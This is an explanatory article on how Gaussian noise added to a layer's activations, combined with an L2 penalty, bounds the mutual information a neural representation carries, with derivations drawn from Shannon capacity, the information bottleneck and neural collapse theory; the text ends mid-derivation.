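# Gaussian noise and L2 penalties as a limit on the information in neural representations

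## What does it mean to limit the information in a representation?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "horse", through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the list before it. Researchers can limit how much information about the input a layer passes on by adding random Gaussian noise to its numbers during training and adding a penalty to the training objective that grows with their size. This is a form of regularisation, which means keeping a network from fitting its training examples too closely. It treats the layer as a communication channel with limited capacity, in the hope that training will favour networks that pass on what the task needs and little else.

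### Encoder, representation and decoder

Choose one layer and cut the network there. The part that leads up to the cut is the encoder. The vector of activations (output numbers) that the chosen layer produces for one input x is the representation, written h. The part after the cut, which computes a prediction ŷ from h, is the decoder:

x → h → ŷ

Nothing in the network determines the right place to cut. We can cut a twelve-layer network between any two adjacent layers, which gives eleven different vectors that could serve as h.

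Training adjusts a network's weights, the numerical parameters of its layers, to reduce a loss, a number that is large when predictions on the training examples are bad. But a network in use has to predict well on examples it was not trained on. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, explain the difference with CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes such as horses, ships and frogs. A learning algorithm is given part of the collection and can measure its error there. It cannot measure the probability of misclassifying a new image, because nobody knows the distribution that images come from. The generalisation gap is the difference between this probability and the training error. A network that errs on 2% of its training images and 30% of new ones has a gap of 28 percentage points, and statisticians would say that it overfits.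 A small gap does not by itself make a network good, since one that guesses at random has no gap but is wrong 90% of the time on both training and new images.

Large networks often fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new data, which Sterkenburg and colleagues call benign interpolation. This contradicts the classical expectation that a model flexible enough to fit perfectly would generalize badly. Since a perfect fit does not show that a network will generalize badly, we have to ask what information the network used to achieve it.

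### Two kinds of memorising

Suppose a classifier has to tell horses from ships, and nearly all the horse photos in its training set come from one photo agency, which stamps a watermark in the corner. The watermark is easier to detect than a horse. A network that relies on it will have a low training error but will fail on horse photos from other sources. Its representation keeps the watermark, a detail of the input, and its decoder uses that detail to classify the photo.

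Suppose that an assistant labelled twenty of the ship photos "horse" by mistake. No pattern in the pictures connects those twenty, so the network can reproduce the wrong labels only if its weights record, in some form, which photos they were. People call this memorising too, though here the network has stored training labels in its weights.

The second kind can be extensive. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), networks trained on CIFAR-10 with every label replaced by a random one fitted the training set perfectly, using the same training settings as with the true labels. Their error on new images was necessarily about 90%, the rate of random guessing.

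*Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns* (Bansal, Pruthi and Belinkov, 2022) similarly distinguishes "heuristic" memorising, where a network learns a shortcut such as the watermark, from "example-level" memorising, where it learns individual examples with their labels. Keeping details in the representation is a broader notion than heuristic memorising, because a representation may contain the watermark, the colour of the sky and the grain of the film without the decoder using any of them.

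### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

To limit information one has to measure it. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, defined the entropy of an uncertain outcome with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ as

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when it is natural (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). When all n outcomes are equally likely, the formula reduces to log n, so a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair die has log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has only about 0.08 bits, because its outcome is nearly certain.

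Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. Someone rolls a die out of sight and then lays a coin on the table, heads up if the number is even and tails up if it is odd. Before seeing the coin, an onlooker faces 2.58 bits of uncertainty about the die. Afterwards three faces remain possible, which is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The coin has removed 1 bit, and that reduction is the mutual information between coin and die:

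I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the average entropy left in X once Y is known. Mutual information is symmetric, so seeing the die would also remove the coin's 1 bit of entropy, because the die determines which side of the coin is up. If the person had simply tossed the coin, the mutual information would be zero.

A channel is anything that takes in one variable and puts out another, perhaps with errors. Shannon gives the example of a line that carries 1,000 binary symbols a second and gets 1 in 100 wrong. This line transmits 919 bits of information a second. The errors reduce the rate by 81 bits rather than 10 because the receiver does not know which ten symbols are wrong. If the line got half the symbols wrong, the receiver would still have 500 correct ones by luck but would learn nothing about what was sent. The capacity of a channel is the largest mutual information between input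 and output that any choice of input can achieve under the given constraints. For a channel that adds Gaussian noise to each number sent, the usual constraint is a limit on the signal's power, which is its mean squared size. The capacity per number then depends only on the ratio of that power to the variance of the noise.

Later processing cannot restore information that a channel has lost. If the person with the die reports the coin over Shannon's line, the listener receives 0.919 bits about the die, and nothing the listener does with the message can raise that figure. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, state this rule, the data processing inequality, for any chain x → z → y in which y depends on x only through z: I(x; z) ≥ I(x; y). Noise at a single layer can therefore limit the information in everything after it, however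 deep the decoder, provided that all information about the photograph passes through that layer. Many modern networks have skip connections, which carry activations around a layer, and the limit would not hold if one of them bypassed the noise.

This literature also often uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q), which measures how far a distribution p lies from a reference distribution q. It is the average of log(p/q) under p, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Mutual information is the average of KL(p‖q) over inputs, where p is the distribution of representations that a given input produces and q is the distribution of representations over all inputs together.

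### Two quantities for two kinds of memorising

These definitions distinguish two kinds of memorising. I(x; h) measures how much information a representation h keeps about its input x, and is a property of a finished network as inputs pass through it. I(w; D) measures how much information the weights w keep about the training set D, which depends on the training process that produced them.

Achille and Soatto explain why the second quantity is a natural sign of overfitting. The regularities of the data need only a bounded amount of storage, however many examples there are, whereas arbitrary labels need storage in proportion to their number. A random choice among ten labels carries log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits. To fit random labels on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10's training portion, the weights must therefore hold about 166,000 bits that have no bearing on any new image. An appendix to *Hallucination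 is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) describes several established bounds on generalisation error that involve the same quantity. It also cites work by Feldman and others, who argue that good generalisation sometimes requires memorising some individual samples, and even some noise, so storing less information is not necessarily better.

A representation can carry a lot of information about its input while the encoder's weights hold little about the training set, and the reverse is also possible. An encoder that copies the photograph, using weights fixed before training, keeps every detail of the input and contains nothing about the training set. An encoder whose weights store a complete table of the training photos and their labels, and which outputs +1 for "horse" and −1 for "ship", has memorised the whole training set, but its representation carries at most 1 bit about the photo.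 Noise added to h acts directly on the information about the input. It doesn't act directly on the table, which the encoder uses before the noise is added, and only experiments can show whether it reduces that kind of memorising in practice.

The watermark carries at most 1 bit, since it is either present or absent, and in a training set where it nearly always appears with horses, that bit predicts the label about as well as the horse does. A tight limit on information gives no reason to discard the watermark, and may even favour it if recognising a horse properly takes more bits. Bansal and colleagues found something similar with handwritten digits that they coloured so that the colour gave away the label. The larger the share of training images that followed the colour rule, the lower the entropy of individual neurons' activations across examples, with a particularly sharp drop when every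 image followed it. In their toy problem, a network trained on shuffled labels showed high entropy instead. They measured the entropy of single neurons rather than I(x; h), so the parallel is loose, but the result is a reason not to treat low information as a sign that a network has learned well.

A limit should ideally exclude information about what Achille and Soatto call a nuisance, which is something that affects the input but is statistically independent of the label. If the agency stamped its photos of horses and ships alike, the watermark would be a nuisance, and any bits used to encode it would be wasted.

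### The method

An ordinary layer without noise has no useful limit of this kind. An activation is a real number, and an encoder could in principle write an entire photograph into the decimal places of a single one. The method removes this possibility with two formulas:

h′ = h + σε, with ε drawn from N(0, I)

total loss = training loss + λ‖h‖²

N(0, I) means that each element of ε is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The number σ sets the size of the activation noise. The norm penalty ‖h‖² is the sum of the squared activations, and λ sets its weight.

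At each training step, the encoder computes h, the program draws fresh noise and adds it to h, and the decoder makes its prediction from the result, h′. The program then computes the training loss from that prediction, adds λ‖h‖², and adjusts the weights of the encoder and decoder to reduce the total. At inference, when the trained network is in use, σ is normally set to zero, so the decoder receives h itself. The penalty is also absent at inference because no loss is computed, but the encoder has already learned to produce small activations.

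The formulas follow Li, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions*, who set σ to 1 and λ to 0.01 in their main experiments. They considered the noise helpful in training and unnecessary at inference. They write the penalty as L₂(h), which doesn't specify whether the norm is squared. The squared norm corresponds to power in Shannon's sense.

The noise and the penalty limit information only when they are used together. With only noise of a fixed size, the encoder could scale up its activations until the noise was negligible. With only the penalty, it could shrink them, and the decoder could scale them back up with nothing lost. Li (2021), in *Concepts, Properties and an Approach for Compositional Generalization*, describes the two as opposing forces. Noise makes inputs with nearby representations hard to tell apart, which causes wrong predictions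 if they need different outputs, so training pushes those representations apart. The penalty pulls all representations towards the origin. Because this limits the available space, distinctions that don't help the prediction should disappear. For example, representations of horses and ships have to stay apart, but a horse under a grey sky and the same horse under a blue one can share a representation. Li offers this as an intuitive picture of what the design is meant to achieve, without a proof that training achieves it.

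### From Shannon to "entropy regularization"

Shannon deliberately left meaning out of his theory. An engineer who designs a telephone line must get every message through, whatever it is about, and the theory has no place for the idea that some bits matter more than others. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, supplied one by bringing in a second variable that determines what is relevant. Their leading example is speech. A transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave, so someone who cares only about the words can compress a recording enormously and lose nothing of interest. Writing T for the compressed version of an input X and Y for the relevant variable, they proposed to minimise

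I(T; X) − βI(T; Y)

The first term penalizes each bit of information kept about the input, and the second rewards bits about the target. When β is zero, the best solution maps every input to the same point, and as β grows without limit, the solution becomes arbitrarily detailed.

Achille and Soatto recount that Tishby and Zaslavsky applied this trade-off to deep networks in 2015 to analyse their layers, and that by 2017 several groups were using it as a training loss. In 1993, Hinton and Van Camp had already proposed minimising the information in the weights rather than in the representation, though no efficient algorithm for this was known at the time.

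Using fixed-size noise with an L2 penalty is simpler than most of these methods. Li and colleagues introduced it as "entropy regularization", one part of a system for understanding new combinations of familiar words. They reasoned that the L2 penalty and the noise together reduce channel capacity, which in turn reduces the entropy of the representation.

The noise and the L2 penalty limit the mutual information I(x; h′) between the input x and the noisy code h′ that the decoder receives. Tishby and colleagues pointed out that this differs from the entropy of the code, which is normally not the quantity to minimise. Adding independent noise raises the entropy of h′. For continuous quantities, entropy also depends on the units, as Shannon noted. Doubling every element of h′ raises its entropy by 1 bit per dimension but reveals nothing more about x, so I(x; h′) stays the same.

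## How many bits can pass through a noisy layer?

The entropy of the noisy code h′ is not the same as its information about the input, but when the noise has a constant size σ the two differ only by a constant. Someone who knows x also knows h, so the only uncertainty left in h′ comes from the noise:

I(x; h′) = H(h′) − H(σε)

The last term depends only on σ. To bound the information, we only have to find the largest entropy h′ can have, which depends on the size of the activations.

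### One activation

Take a layer with a single activation h, whose power P is the average of h² over inputs. The noise has mean zero and is independent of h, so the average of h′² is P + σ². Among all distributions with a given mean square v, the Gaussian with mean zero has the largest entropy. To prove this, let p be any density with mean square v, and let g be the Gaussian density with mean 0 and variance v. Since KL(p‖g) is never negative,

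−∫ p(t) ln p(t) dt ≤ −∫ p(t) ln g(t) dt

The left side is the entropy of p. On the right, ln g(t) equals −½ ln(2πv) − t²/(2v), so the integral depends on p only through the average of t², which is v. The right side therefore has the same value for every such p. Setting p = g shows that this value is the entropy of g, ½ ln(2πev), so no such p can have higher entropy than g.

The entropy of h′ is thus at most ½ log₂(2πe(P + σ²)) bits, and the entropy of the noise is exactly ½ log₂(2πeσ²). Subtracting gives

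I(x; h′) ≤ ½ log₂(1 + P/σ²) bits

An encoder reaches this limit if its activation is Gaussian over the inputs, with mean 0 and variance P, because the sum of two independent Gaussians is also Gaussian. The right-hand side is therefore the capacity of the channel. Xie's *Lecture 18*, from a course on information theory, describes capacity intuitively as the logarithm of the number of inputs that a receiver can tell apart. A capacity of 2 bits corresponds to four distinguishable levels of activation, and in general the number of levels is √(1 + P/σ²).

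### Many activations

With k activations, each receives its own independent noise. The Gaussian again has the largest entropy, now among all distributions with the same covariance matrix, as Wang (2020) states in *Information Theory & Coding*. Writing K for the covariance matrix of h and Id for the identity matrix, the same subtraction gives

I(x; h′) ≤ ½ log₂ det(Id + K/σ²) ≤ (k/2) log₂(1 + P/σ²)

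Here P is the average squared activation per dimension, E‖h‖²/k, where E is the average over inputs. An encoder reaches the limit on the right only if its activations are independent and Gaussian, with mean zero and equal variance. Duplicate activations waste power. If two activations, each with a signal-to-noise ratio of 3, always have the same value, together they carry at most ½ log₂ 7, or about 1.4 bits, whereas two independent ones could carry 2. A nonzero mean also wastes power, since an activation that equals 5 for every input has a power of 25 but carries no information.

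| Signal-to-noise ratio P/σ² | Bits per dimension | Levels per dimension | Bits for 256 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 128 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 256 |
| 15 | 2 | 4 | 512 |
| 255 | 4 | 16 | 1,024 |

A count of 1.4 levels is hard to interpret for one neuron but makes sense for many together, which Xie explains with spheres. In a high-dimensional space, the noise almost always moves a vector h by a distance close to σ√k, so the noisy versions of one h fill a ball of about that radius. The noisy versions of all the vectors that the power limit allows fill a larger ball, of radius √(k(P + σ²)). The ratio of the two volumes, (1 + P/σ²)^(k/2), is roughly the number of small balls that fit into the large one without overlapping, and the logarithm of this number is the capacity. When the noise is as strong as the signal, 256 dimensions have room for about 2¹²⁸ distinguishable codes.

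Spreading the power equally is best only because σ is the same in every dimension. For channels with unequal noise, the best allocation is "water-filling", which Xie explains in *Lecture 19*. The total power is like water poured into a vessel with an uneven bottom, whose height under each channel is that channel's noise variance. Each channel receives power equal to the depth of water above it. With noise variances of 1, 2 and 6 and a total power of 5, the water settles at a level of 4, so the channels receive 3, 2 and 0 units of power and carry 1.5 bits altogether. With equal noise the bottom is flat, and every dimension receives the same share. This allocation maximizes the bits carried, but a network trained on a task has a different goal. It may leave many dimensions unused, because using a dimension helps only if it lowers the training loss by more than it raises the norm penalty.

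### The norm penalty is a bound in nats

The capacity formula contains a logarithm, and the norm penalty does not. The inequality ln(1 + x) ≤ x connects them. Setting x = P/σ² and using kP = E‖h‖², we get

I(x; h′) ≤ (k/2) ln(1 + P/σ²) ≤ E‖h‖²/(2σ²) nats

So the average squared norm, divided by 2σ², is an upper bound on the information regardless of the number of dimensions. The penalty therefore still limits the information when neurons are added to the layer. Suppose that E‖h‖² is 10σ². One dimension can then carry at most 1.7 bits, ten dimensions 5 bits and a hundred dimensions 6.9 bits, but no layer, however wide, can carry more than 7.2 bits. Xie gives the equivalent result for radio and telephone signals, whose capacity levels off as bandwidth grows at fixed power.

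The bound is close to the capacity for weak signals but very loose for strong ones. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, it allows 0.72 bits per dimension where the capacity is 0.5. At a ratio of 255, it allows 184 bits where the capacity is 4. As a result, the penalty favors spreading information thinly over many dimensions rather than packing it into a few. For example, raising one activation from 2 bits to 4 takes another 240σ² of power, but four unused activations could carry the same 2 extra bits, at half a bit each, with only 4σ².

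### The same limit from a KL divergence

A second derivation leads to the same formulas and explains what the penalty measures for a single input. Given x, the noisy code h′ has the distribution N(h, σ²I). Compare this with a reference distribution N(0, s²I) that is the same for all inputs. The KL divergence between the two Gaussians, in nats, is

KL = ½ [ (‖h‖² + kσ²)/s² − k + k ln(s²/σ²) ]

The divergence from any reference r, averaged over inputs, equals I(x; h′) + KL(q‖r), where q is the distribution of h′ over all inputs. KL(q‖r) is never negative, so the average divergence is an upper bound on the information for any s².

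Averaging the bound over inputs replaces ‖h‖² with kP. The averaged bound is tightest at s² = P + σ², where its derivative with respect to s² is zero. The first two terms in the brackets then cancel, leaving (k/2) ln(1 + P/σ²), which is the capacity again.

If we set s² = σ² instead, the logarithm vanishes, kσ²/s² cancels with k, and the divergence is exactly ‖h‖²/(2σ²). Up to a constant factor, the norm penalty on one photograph is therefore the divergence between that photograph's noisy code and noise alone. A photograph that the encoder maps to zero has zero penalty, and h′ then contains no information about it except that its code is zero. Methods that let the network learn the size of its noise start from the same divergence, but their σ varies with the input, so the formula doesn't simplify in this way.

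### Why neither ingredient works alone

Suppose we add noise but no penalty. MacKay (2002), in *Error-Correcting Codes & Real Channels*, points out that a sender who can put any real number into a Gaussian channel can send an enormous string of digits in a single use. The sender writes the digits as one huge number and adds zeros at the end, so that the message can still be recovered after the noise changes the last few digits. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three 8-bit colour values each, or 24,576 bits, so one activation could carry it as an integer of about 7,400 digits. Three or four zeros at the end would protect it from noise with σ = 1.

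A real network cannot do quite this because its activations are 16-bit or 32-bit numbers, but it can still transmit more information by multiplying all its activations by the same factor. Each doubling of h quadruples P, which adds about 1 bit per dimension once the signal is much stronger than the noise.

Training does not always enlarge the activations enough to escape the noise. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, trained small networks to classify handwritten digits with Gaussian noise on every hidden neuron. The networks made 50 errors on average without noise, 51 with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, 86 with 0.2, and 2,200 with 0.5. At the highest setting, the activations were evidently still too small to escape the noise. A bounded activation function can make escape impossible. Tanh, for instance, keeps every activation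 between −1 and 1, so P cannot exceed 1.

With the penalty alone, the encoder can shrink h instead. Dividing h by a thousand makes the penalty a million times smaller and loses no information. Kirsch, Lyle and Gal (2020), in *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks*, confirmed in a toy experiment that shrinking a noise-free representation doesn't change the training error until rounding errors interfere. They recommend using both the noise and the penalty, in nearly the form described here. They penalise the squared norm after adding the noise, but on average ‖h + σε‖² is ‖h‖² + kσ², and the constant kσ² doesn't affect training.

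In *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Amjad and Geiger (2018) proved that if the input varies continuously, the mutual information between the input and a deterministic layer, one without noise, is infinite for almost every choice of weights. The theorem covers smooth activation functions whose slope is always positive, such as tanh and the sigmoid, as well as the leaky ReLU, which passes positive values unchanged and shrinks negative ones. The theorem does not cover the ordinary ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, because it can map a whole region of inputs to one point.

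When the set of inputs is finite, the mutual information is finite but equally uninformative. Goldfeld and colleagues explain that, for strictly increasing activation functions and almost all weights, every input gets its own representation, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the input. For 4,096 equally likely inputs, it is 12 bits in every layer, both before and after training, even if later layers have fewer neurons. The network can keep the differences between inputs in arbitrarily fine variations of its activations.

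*How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) treats a finite set of inputs as general enough for a realistic implementation on a computer, so "infinite" is an idealisation. In practice, it means that only the size of the input and the precision of the arithmetic limit the information, not the layer's weights or the norm penalty. Additive Gaussian noise changes this. With noise, as *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) describes, each input has a cloud of possible codes around its representation, and the mutual information decreases as the clouds of different inputs overlap more. The information then depends on the distances between representations, which the penalty can affect.

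### Only λσ² matters

The two loopholes are really one, as a change of units shows. Let u = h/σ be the representation measured in units of the noise. The decoder receives σ(u + ε), and a flexible decoder can absorb the factor σ into its first layer. The objective becomes

total loss = training loss computed from u + ε, plus λσ²‖u‖²

The two settings now appear only as the product λσ². If the encoder and decoder can rescale freely, the best solutions for σ = 1 with λ = 0.01, σ = 0.1 with λ = 1, and σ = 10 with λ = 0.0001 carry the same information and give the same predictions. Only the scale of h differs. Setting either σ or λ to zero makes the product zero and removes the limit on the information.

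In these units the bound on the information is E‖u‖²/2 nats, and the average penalty is λσ²E‖u‖². The penalty is therefore 2λσ² per nat of the bound. Li and colleagues used σ = 1 and λ = 0.01, which gives 0.02 per nat of the bound.

Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so the loss is also in nats. Information about the input can reduce this loss by at most the number of nats that h′ carries, which is at most E‖h‖²/(2σ²). If 2λσ² is 1 or more, the L2 penalty is at least as large as this reduction, and no solution is better than setting h to zero for all inputs and guessing from the label frequencies. Useful settings must therefore have λσ² below ½.

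Even below the ceiling, the L2 penalty limits how much information the representation carries. A network that outputs h = 0 and guesses among ten equally common classes has a total loss of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. The best solution has a total loss no higher than that, so its penalty is at most 2.3. If each nat of information requires a penalty of at least 0.02, the representation carries at most 115 nats, or 166 bits. A trained network may well use far less.

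The L2 penalty is proportional to an upper bound on the information, not to the information itself. Because the bound is loose for strong signals, adding a bit increases the penalty much more in a dimension that already carries several bits than in one that carries none. Kirsch and colleagues make the related point that the coefficient of the squared norm does not correspond to the trade-off parameter of any one information bottleneck objective.

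### What upsets the rule in practice

The argument about λσ² assumes that the encoder can change the scale of h at no cost, and in many networks it can't.

A normalisation layer just before the noise is the clearest exception. Layer normalisation shifts and rescales each input's activations to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the dimensions. Then ‖h‖² equals k for every input, so the penalty is constant and λ has no effect on training. The capacity is at most (k/2) log₂(1 + 1/σ²), and only σ can change it. Many versions then multiply the activations by a learned gain, and the penalty can still limit capacity by shrinking that gain. Normalisation after the noise doesn't cause this problem, because it only does some of the rescaling that the decoder would otherwise do.

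A language model looks up a vector for each word in an embedding table. If training leaves this table unchanged, an L2 penalty on its vectors has no effect. The noise still limits the information the vectors can carry, but the limit depends on the power the table already has.

The initial scale matters because training doesn't start from the best solution. If a network starts with activations of about 1, then σ = 10 gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.01, and the decoder's input is almost all noise. The network has to enlarge its activations before it can learn much from them, and it may learn to ignore the input instead. With σ = 0.1 and λ = 1, the same network starts with a ratio of 100 and a heavy penalty. The two settings have equivalent best solutions, but training may not reach them from both starting points. Weight decay, a penalty on the weights, also breaks the equivalence, because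 scaling up the encoder and scaling down the decoder changes the size of the weights. The argument also fails if the noise is proportional to the activation, because the noise then grows with h.

### What the bound leaves open

Capacity is an upper limit, and an encoder can fall well short of it. Engineers have come close to it with elaborate codes. Xie calculates a capacity of 36 kilobits a second for a telephone line on which the signal is 2,000 times as strong as the noise, and modems reached 33.6. A classifier has no reason to use such codes. Suppose it has to send one bit, "horse" or "ship", through a single activation with σ = 1. If it uses +1 and −1, the noise flips the sign for 16% of photographs. If it uses +3 and −3, the noise flips the sign for about one photograph in 740. The power is then 9 and the capacity is 1.66 bits, but the message is only 1 bit. The norm bound for the same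 code is 4.5 nats, or 6.5 bits.

The mutual information across a Gaussian channel with a power constraint equals the capacity only when the input h has a Gaussian distribution. This is a problem for an argument in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (Li, 2025), which presents the method as such a channel. Li reasons that the penalty lowers the capacity until it equals the rate of information that the task requires, so that the required rate, the actual mutual information and the capacity all coincide. The three do not coincide, because the representations Li hopes to obtain are not Gaussian. They have as few distinct values as possible, and in the worked example h should have exactly two. Li offers the argument as an intuition, and it is a reasonable one about the direction in which the penalty pushes the capacity.

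The limit may also be too high to prevent memorising. A representation needs only log₂ 50,000, or 15.6, bits to identify each of 50,000 training photographs, while a layer of 256 activations with a ratio of 1 has a capacity of 128 bits. If the encoder gave each photograph a random vector with elements of typical size σ, two such vectors would be about 22.6σ apart. The decoder would confuse them only if the noise moved one of them more than 11 standard deviations towards the other, which is half the distance between them. Every training photograph would therefore remain recognisable even with noise as strong as the signal. To bring the capacity of this layer below 15.6 bits, the power has to be less than 9% of the noise variance.

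Moreover, the penalty applies only to an average and sets no hard limit, so a few inputs can have very large activations if the rest have small ones. If the network gives "horse" a probability of 1% on one of the ship photographs that an assistant mislabelled "horse", its loss on that photograph is 4.6 nats. With a penalty weight of 0.02 per nat, removing that loss would lower the training objective even if it added 200 nats to the norm bound for this photograph, because the penalty would rise by only 4 nats.

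Capacity measures how many bits a layer can carry, regardless of what they describe. Amjad and Geiger criticise mutual information as a training goal for a similar reason. Relabelling the representations in any reversible way leaves it unchanged, so it cannot distinguish a code that separates the classes into groups from one that scatters them at random. Noise partly fixes this by making nearby codes easy to confuse, so that mutual information depends on the distances between them. But the subject still makes no difference. An activation of ±3 that records whether the sky is grey incurs the same L2 penalty, and survives the noise as well, as one that records whether there is a horse, so any preference for the horse must come from the training loss.

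## What do the noise and the penalty do to a representation in training?

The smallest useful representation is a single activation that separates horses from ships. During training, the noise pushes the activation's values for the two classes apart, while the L2 penalty pulls them towards zero, so they settle at an intermediate distance from each other.

### Two codes on a line

Suppose every horse has the code +a and every ship −a, with the two classes equally common and σ = 1. A decoder that classifies by the sign of h′ gets 16% of photographs wrong when a is 1, 2.3% when a is 2 and 0.13% when a is 3. For an ideal decoder, which gives each class its correct probability at every value of h′, the average cross-entropy loss for these values of a is about 0.36, 0.06 and 0.004 nats. The penalty is λ, 4λ and 9λ. With λ = 0.01, moving the codes from ±1 to ±2 lowers the loss by 0.30 and raises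 the penalty by 0.03. Moving them on to ±3 lowers the loss by only 0.056 and raises the penalty by 0.05, so the total barely falls. The total is lowest at about a = 2.5.

| λ, with σ = 1 | Best a | Photographs on the wrong side of zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.2 | 0.06% |
| 0.01 | 2.5 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 7% |
| 0.5 or more | 0 | 50% |

The noise pushes two codes apart only if they need different outputs. This push is strong while their noise distributions overlap and almost zero once the codes are a few σ apart. The penalty pulls every code toward zero with strength 2λh, in proportion to its distance from zero. Because the tails of a Gaussian fall off so fast, making λ a hundred times larger only halves the distance between the codes.

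Li builds the method on this difference in steepness. As the representation gains information, the prediction loss should fall rapidly until the representation has what the task needs, then stay flat. The penalty should rise gently throughout, so the sum is lowest near the point where the prediction loss levels off. Li also argues that gradient descent by itself follows the steepest slope, so early in training it picks up every clue that helps, including redundant ones. The noise and the penalty are meant to counteract this.

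### Why inputs with the same output share a code

With more than two photographs, we can ask what happens to two horses. Hold the decoder g fixed. An input with target y and code h contributes

F(h) = E[loss(g(h + σε), y)] + λ‖h‖²

to the training objective, where E is the average over the noise. The photograph itself appears in this formula only through h. Two photographs with the same target therefore have the same F, and if F has a single lowest point and the encoder is free to place each code anywhere, both codes end up there. The brown horse and the white horse merge, although no term in the loss mentions colour.

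Photographs merge according to their labels in the training set, regardless of what they show. The ships that an assistant mislabelled as "horse" have the same F as the real horses, so a free encoder moves them to the same point.

With a linear decoder, the lowest point is always unique. The squared loss and the cross-entropy loss are then both convex in h, like a bowl that may have a flat floor, and averaging over the noise keeps them convex. Adding λ‖h‖² makes the bowl curve upwards in every direction, so it has only one lowest point. Noise alone does not guarantee this. If h has two elements and the decoder uses only the first, a horse represented at (3, 0) has the same loss as one at (3, 5), with or without noise, so only the penalty pushes the second element to 0.

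Mathematicians have proved versions of this argument while studying neural collapse. In 2020 Papyan and colleagues observed that when training continues after the training error has reached zero, the last-layer representations of each class move closer to their mean. To explain this, theorists usually use the unconstrained features model, in which the code of each training example is a free variable. Tirer and Bruna (2022), in *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse*, analysed this model for the squared loss, with squared penalties on the codes and on the weights of a linear decoder. They proved that all codes of a class coincide at every global minimum. Without the penalties there are infinitely many global minima, and *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) had shown that the codes of each class coincide at only some of them. Tirer and Bruna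 point out that gradient descent from a random start typically reaches a minimum where they do not coincide.

Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* that the same two penalties leave no bad local minima for cross-entropy either. Every point where the gradient vanishes is either a merged global minimum or a saddle that gradient descent can escape. They connect merging with the information bottleneck, since a representation that keeps only the label does not vary within a class.

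None of these theorems involves noise. Penalties on the codes and on the decoder's weights are enough to merge codes, so merged codes in a trained network do not by themselves show that limited capacity caused the merging.

### When codes stay apart

A deeper decoder can give F several lowest points. Suppose g outputs "ship" near zero and "horse" on both sides of it. F for every horse can then be equally low at +4 and −4, so we could move all the horses to +4 without changing the total. With a free encoder, then, at least one of the best solutions always has merged codes. But gradient descent moves each code downhill from where it is, so each horse tends to stay on the side where it started and may never cross the region where g outputs "ship".

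Real encoders also can't place each photograph's representation freely, because all photographs share the same weights. Two very different pictures of horses may be too far apart in the early layers for the later ones to bring them together. Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse*, model this limitation by adding a term β‖h − h₀‖², where h₀ is the representation of the same input in an earlier layer. A large β represents an encoder that can change the representation only a little between the two layers. They proved that the variation within classes, relative to the variation between them, is smaller in h than in h₀. In practical networks, they note, this relative variation decreases during training and then levels off above zero, at a value that depends on the dataset, the architecture and the settings.

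*Beyond Unconstrained Features* (2024) first proves merging for nonnegative codes, such as the outputs of a ReLU, where the class means end up at right angles to one another. It then examines whether a two-layer ReLU network can reach that arrangement on a given dataset. According to *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026), later work has extended the theorems to wide networks, residual networks and transformers, but nearly all of it describes the end state. What triggers the merging during training remains poorly understood.

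### Unused directions and collapse

If an activation makes no difference to the prediction, its only gradient comes from the penalty. As long as the encoder can change the activation without affecting anything else, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies it by 1 − 2ηλ. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, it halves about every 350 steps. The noise stays the same size, so the signal in that dimension shrinks relative to the noise, and the decoder can lower its loss by reducing its weights there. Smaller weights further weaken the reason to keep the activation.

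The noise and the penalty can eliminate a direction in the space of representations, which need not correspond to an individual neuron. Rotation doesn't change the distribution of Gaussian noise of equal size in every dimension, or the value of ‖h‖². A layer that carries one useful signal can therefore put it all in one neuron or spread it over 256 in fixed proportions, with the same penalty and the same confusion rate. An activation function such as the ReLU breaks this symmetry, because a rotated representation may need negative values that the layer cannot produce.

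Raising the penalty removes weak clues before strong ones. For the two classes above, the code shrinks to zero when λσ² reaches ½ (only the product of λ and σ² matters to the best solution). That threshold applies to an activation that can record the label itself. If the activation can record only a clue that agrees with the label for 75% of photographs in each class, the information it gives about the label is at most a quarter of the information it carries about the clue, so the threshold is a quarter as high, at 0.125. For a clue that agrees 98% of the time, such as a watermark on nearly all the horses, the threshold is 0.46, so a reliable shortcut survives almost as high a penalty as the label itself would.

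### Noise as a smoother

There is another explanation of what the noise does, and it makes no use of information theory. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, studied noise on the inputs of a network. His calculation applies equally to a decoder whose input is h. For small noise, expand the decoder's output around h:

g(h + σε) ≈ g(h) + σJε + terms in σ² from the curvature of g

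J is the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of each output with respect to each activation. Put this into the squared loss and average over the noise. Everything linear in ε vanishes, and up to order σ² we get

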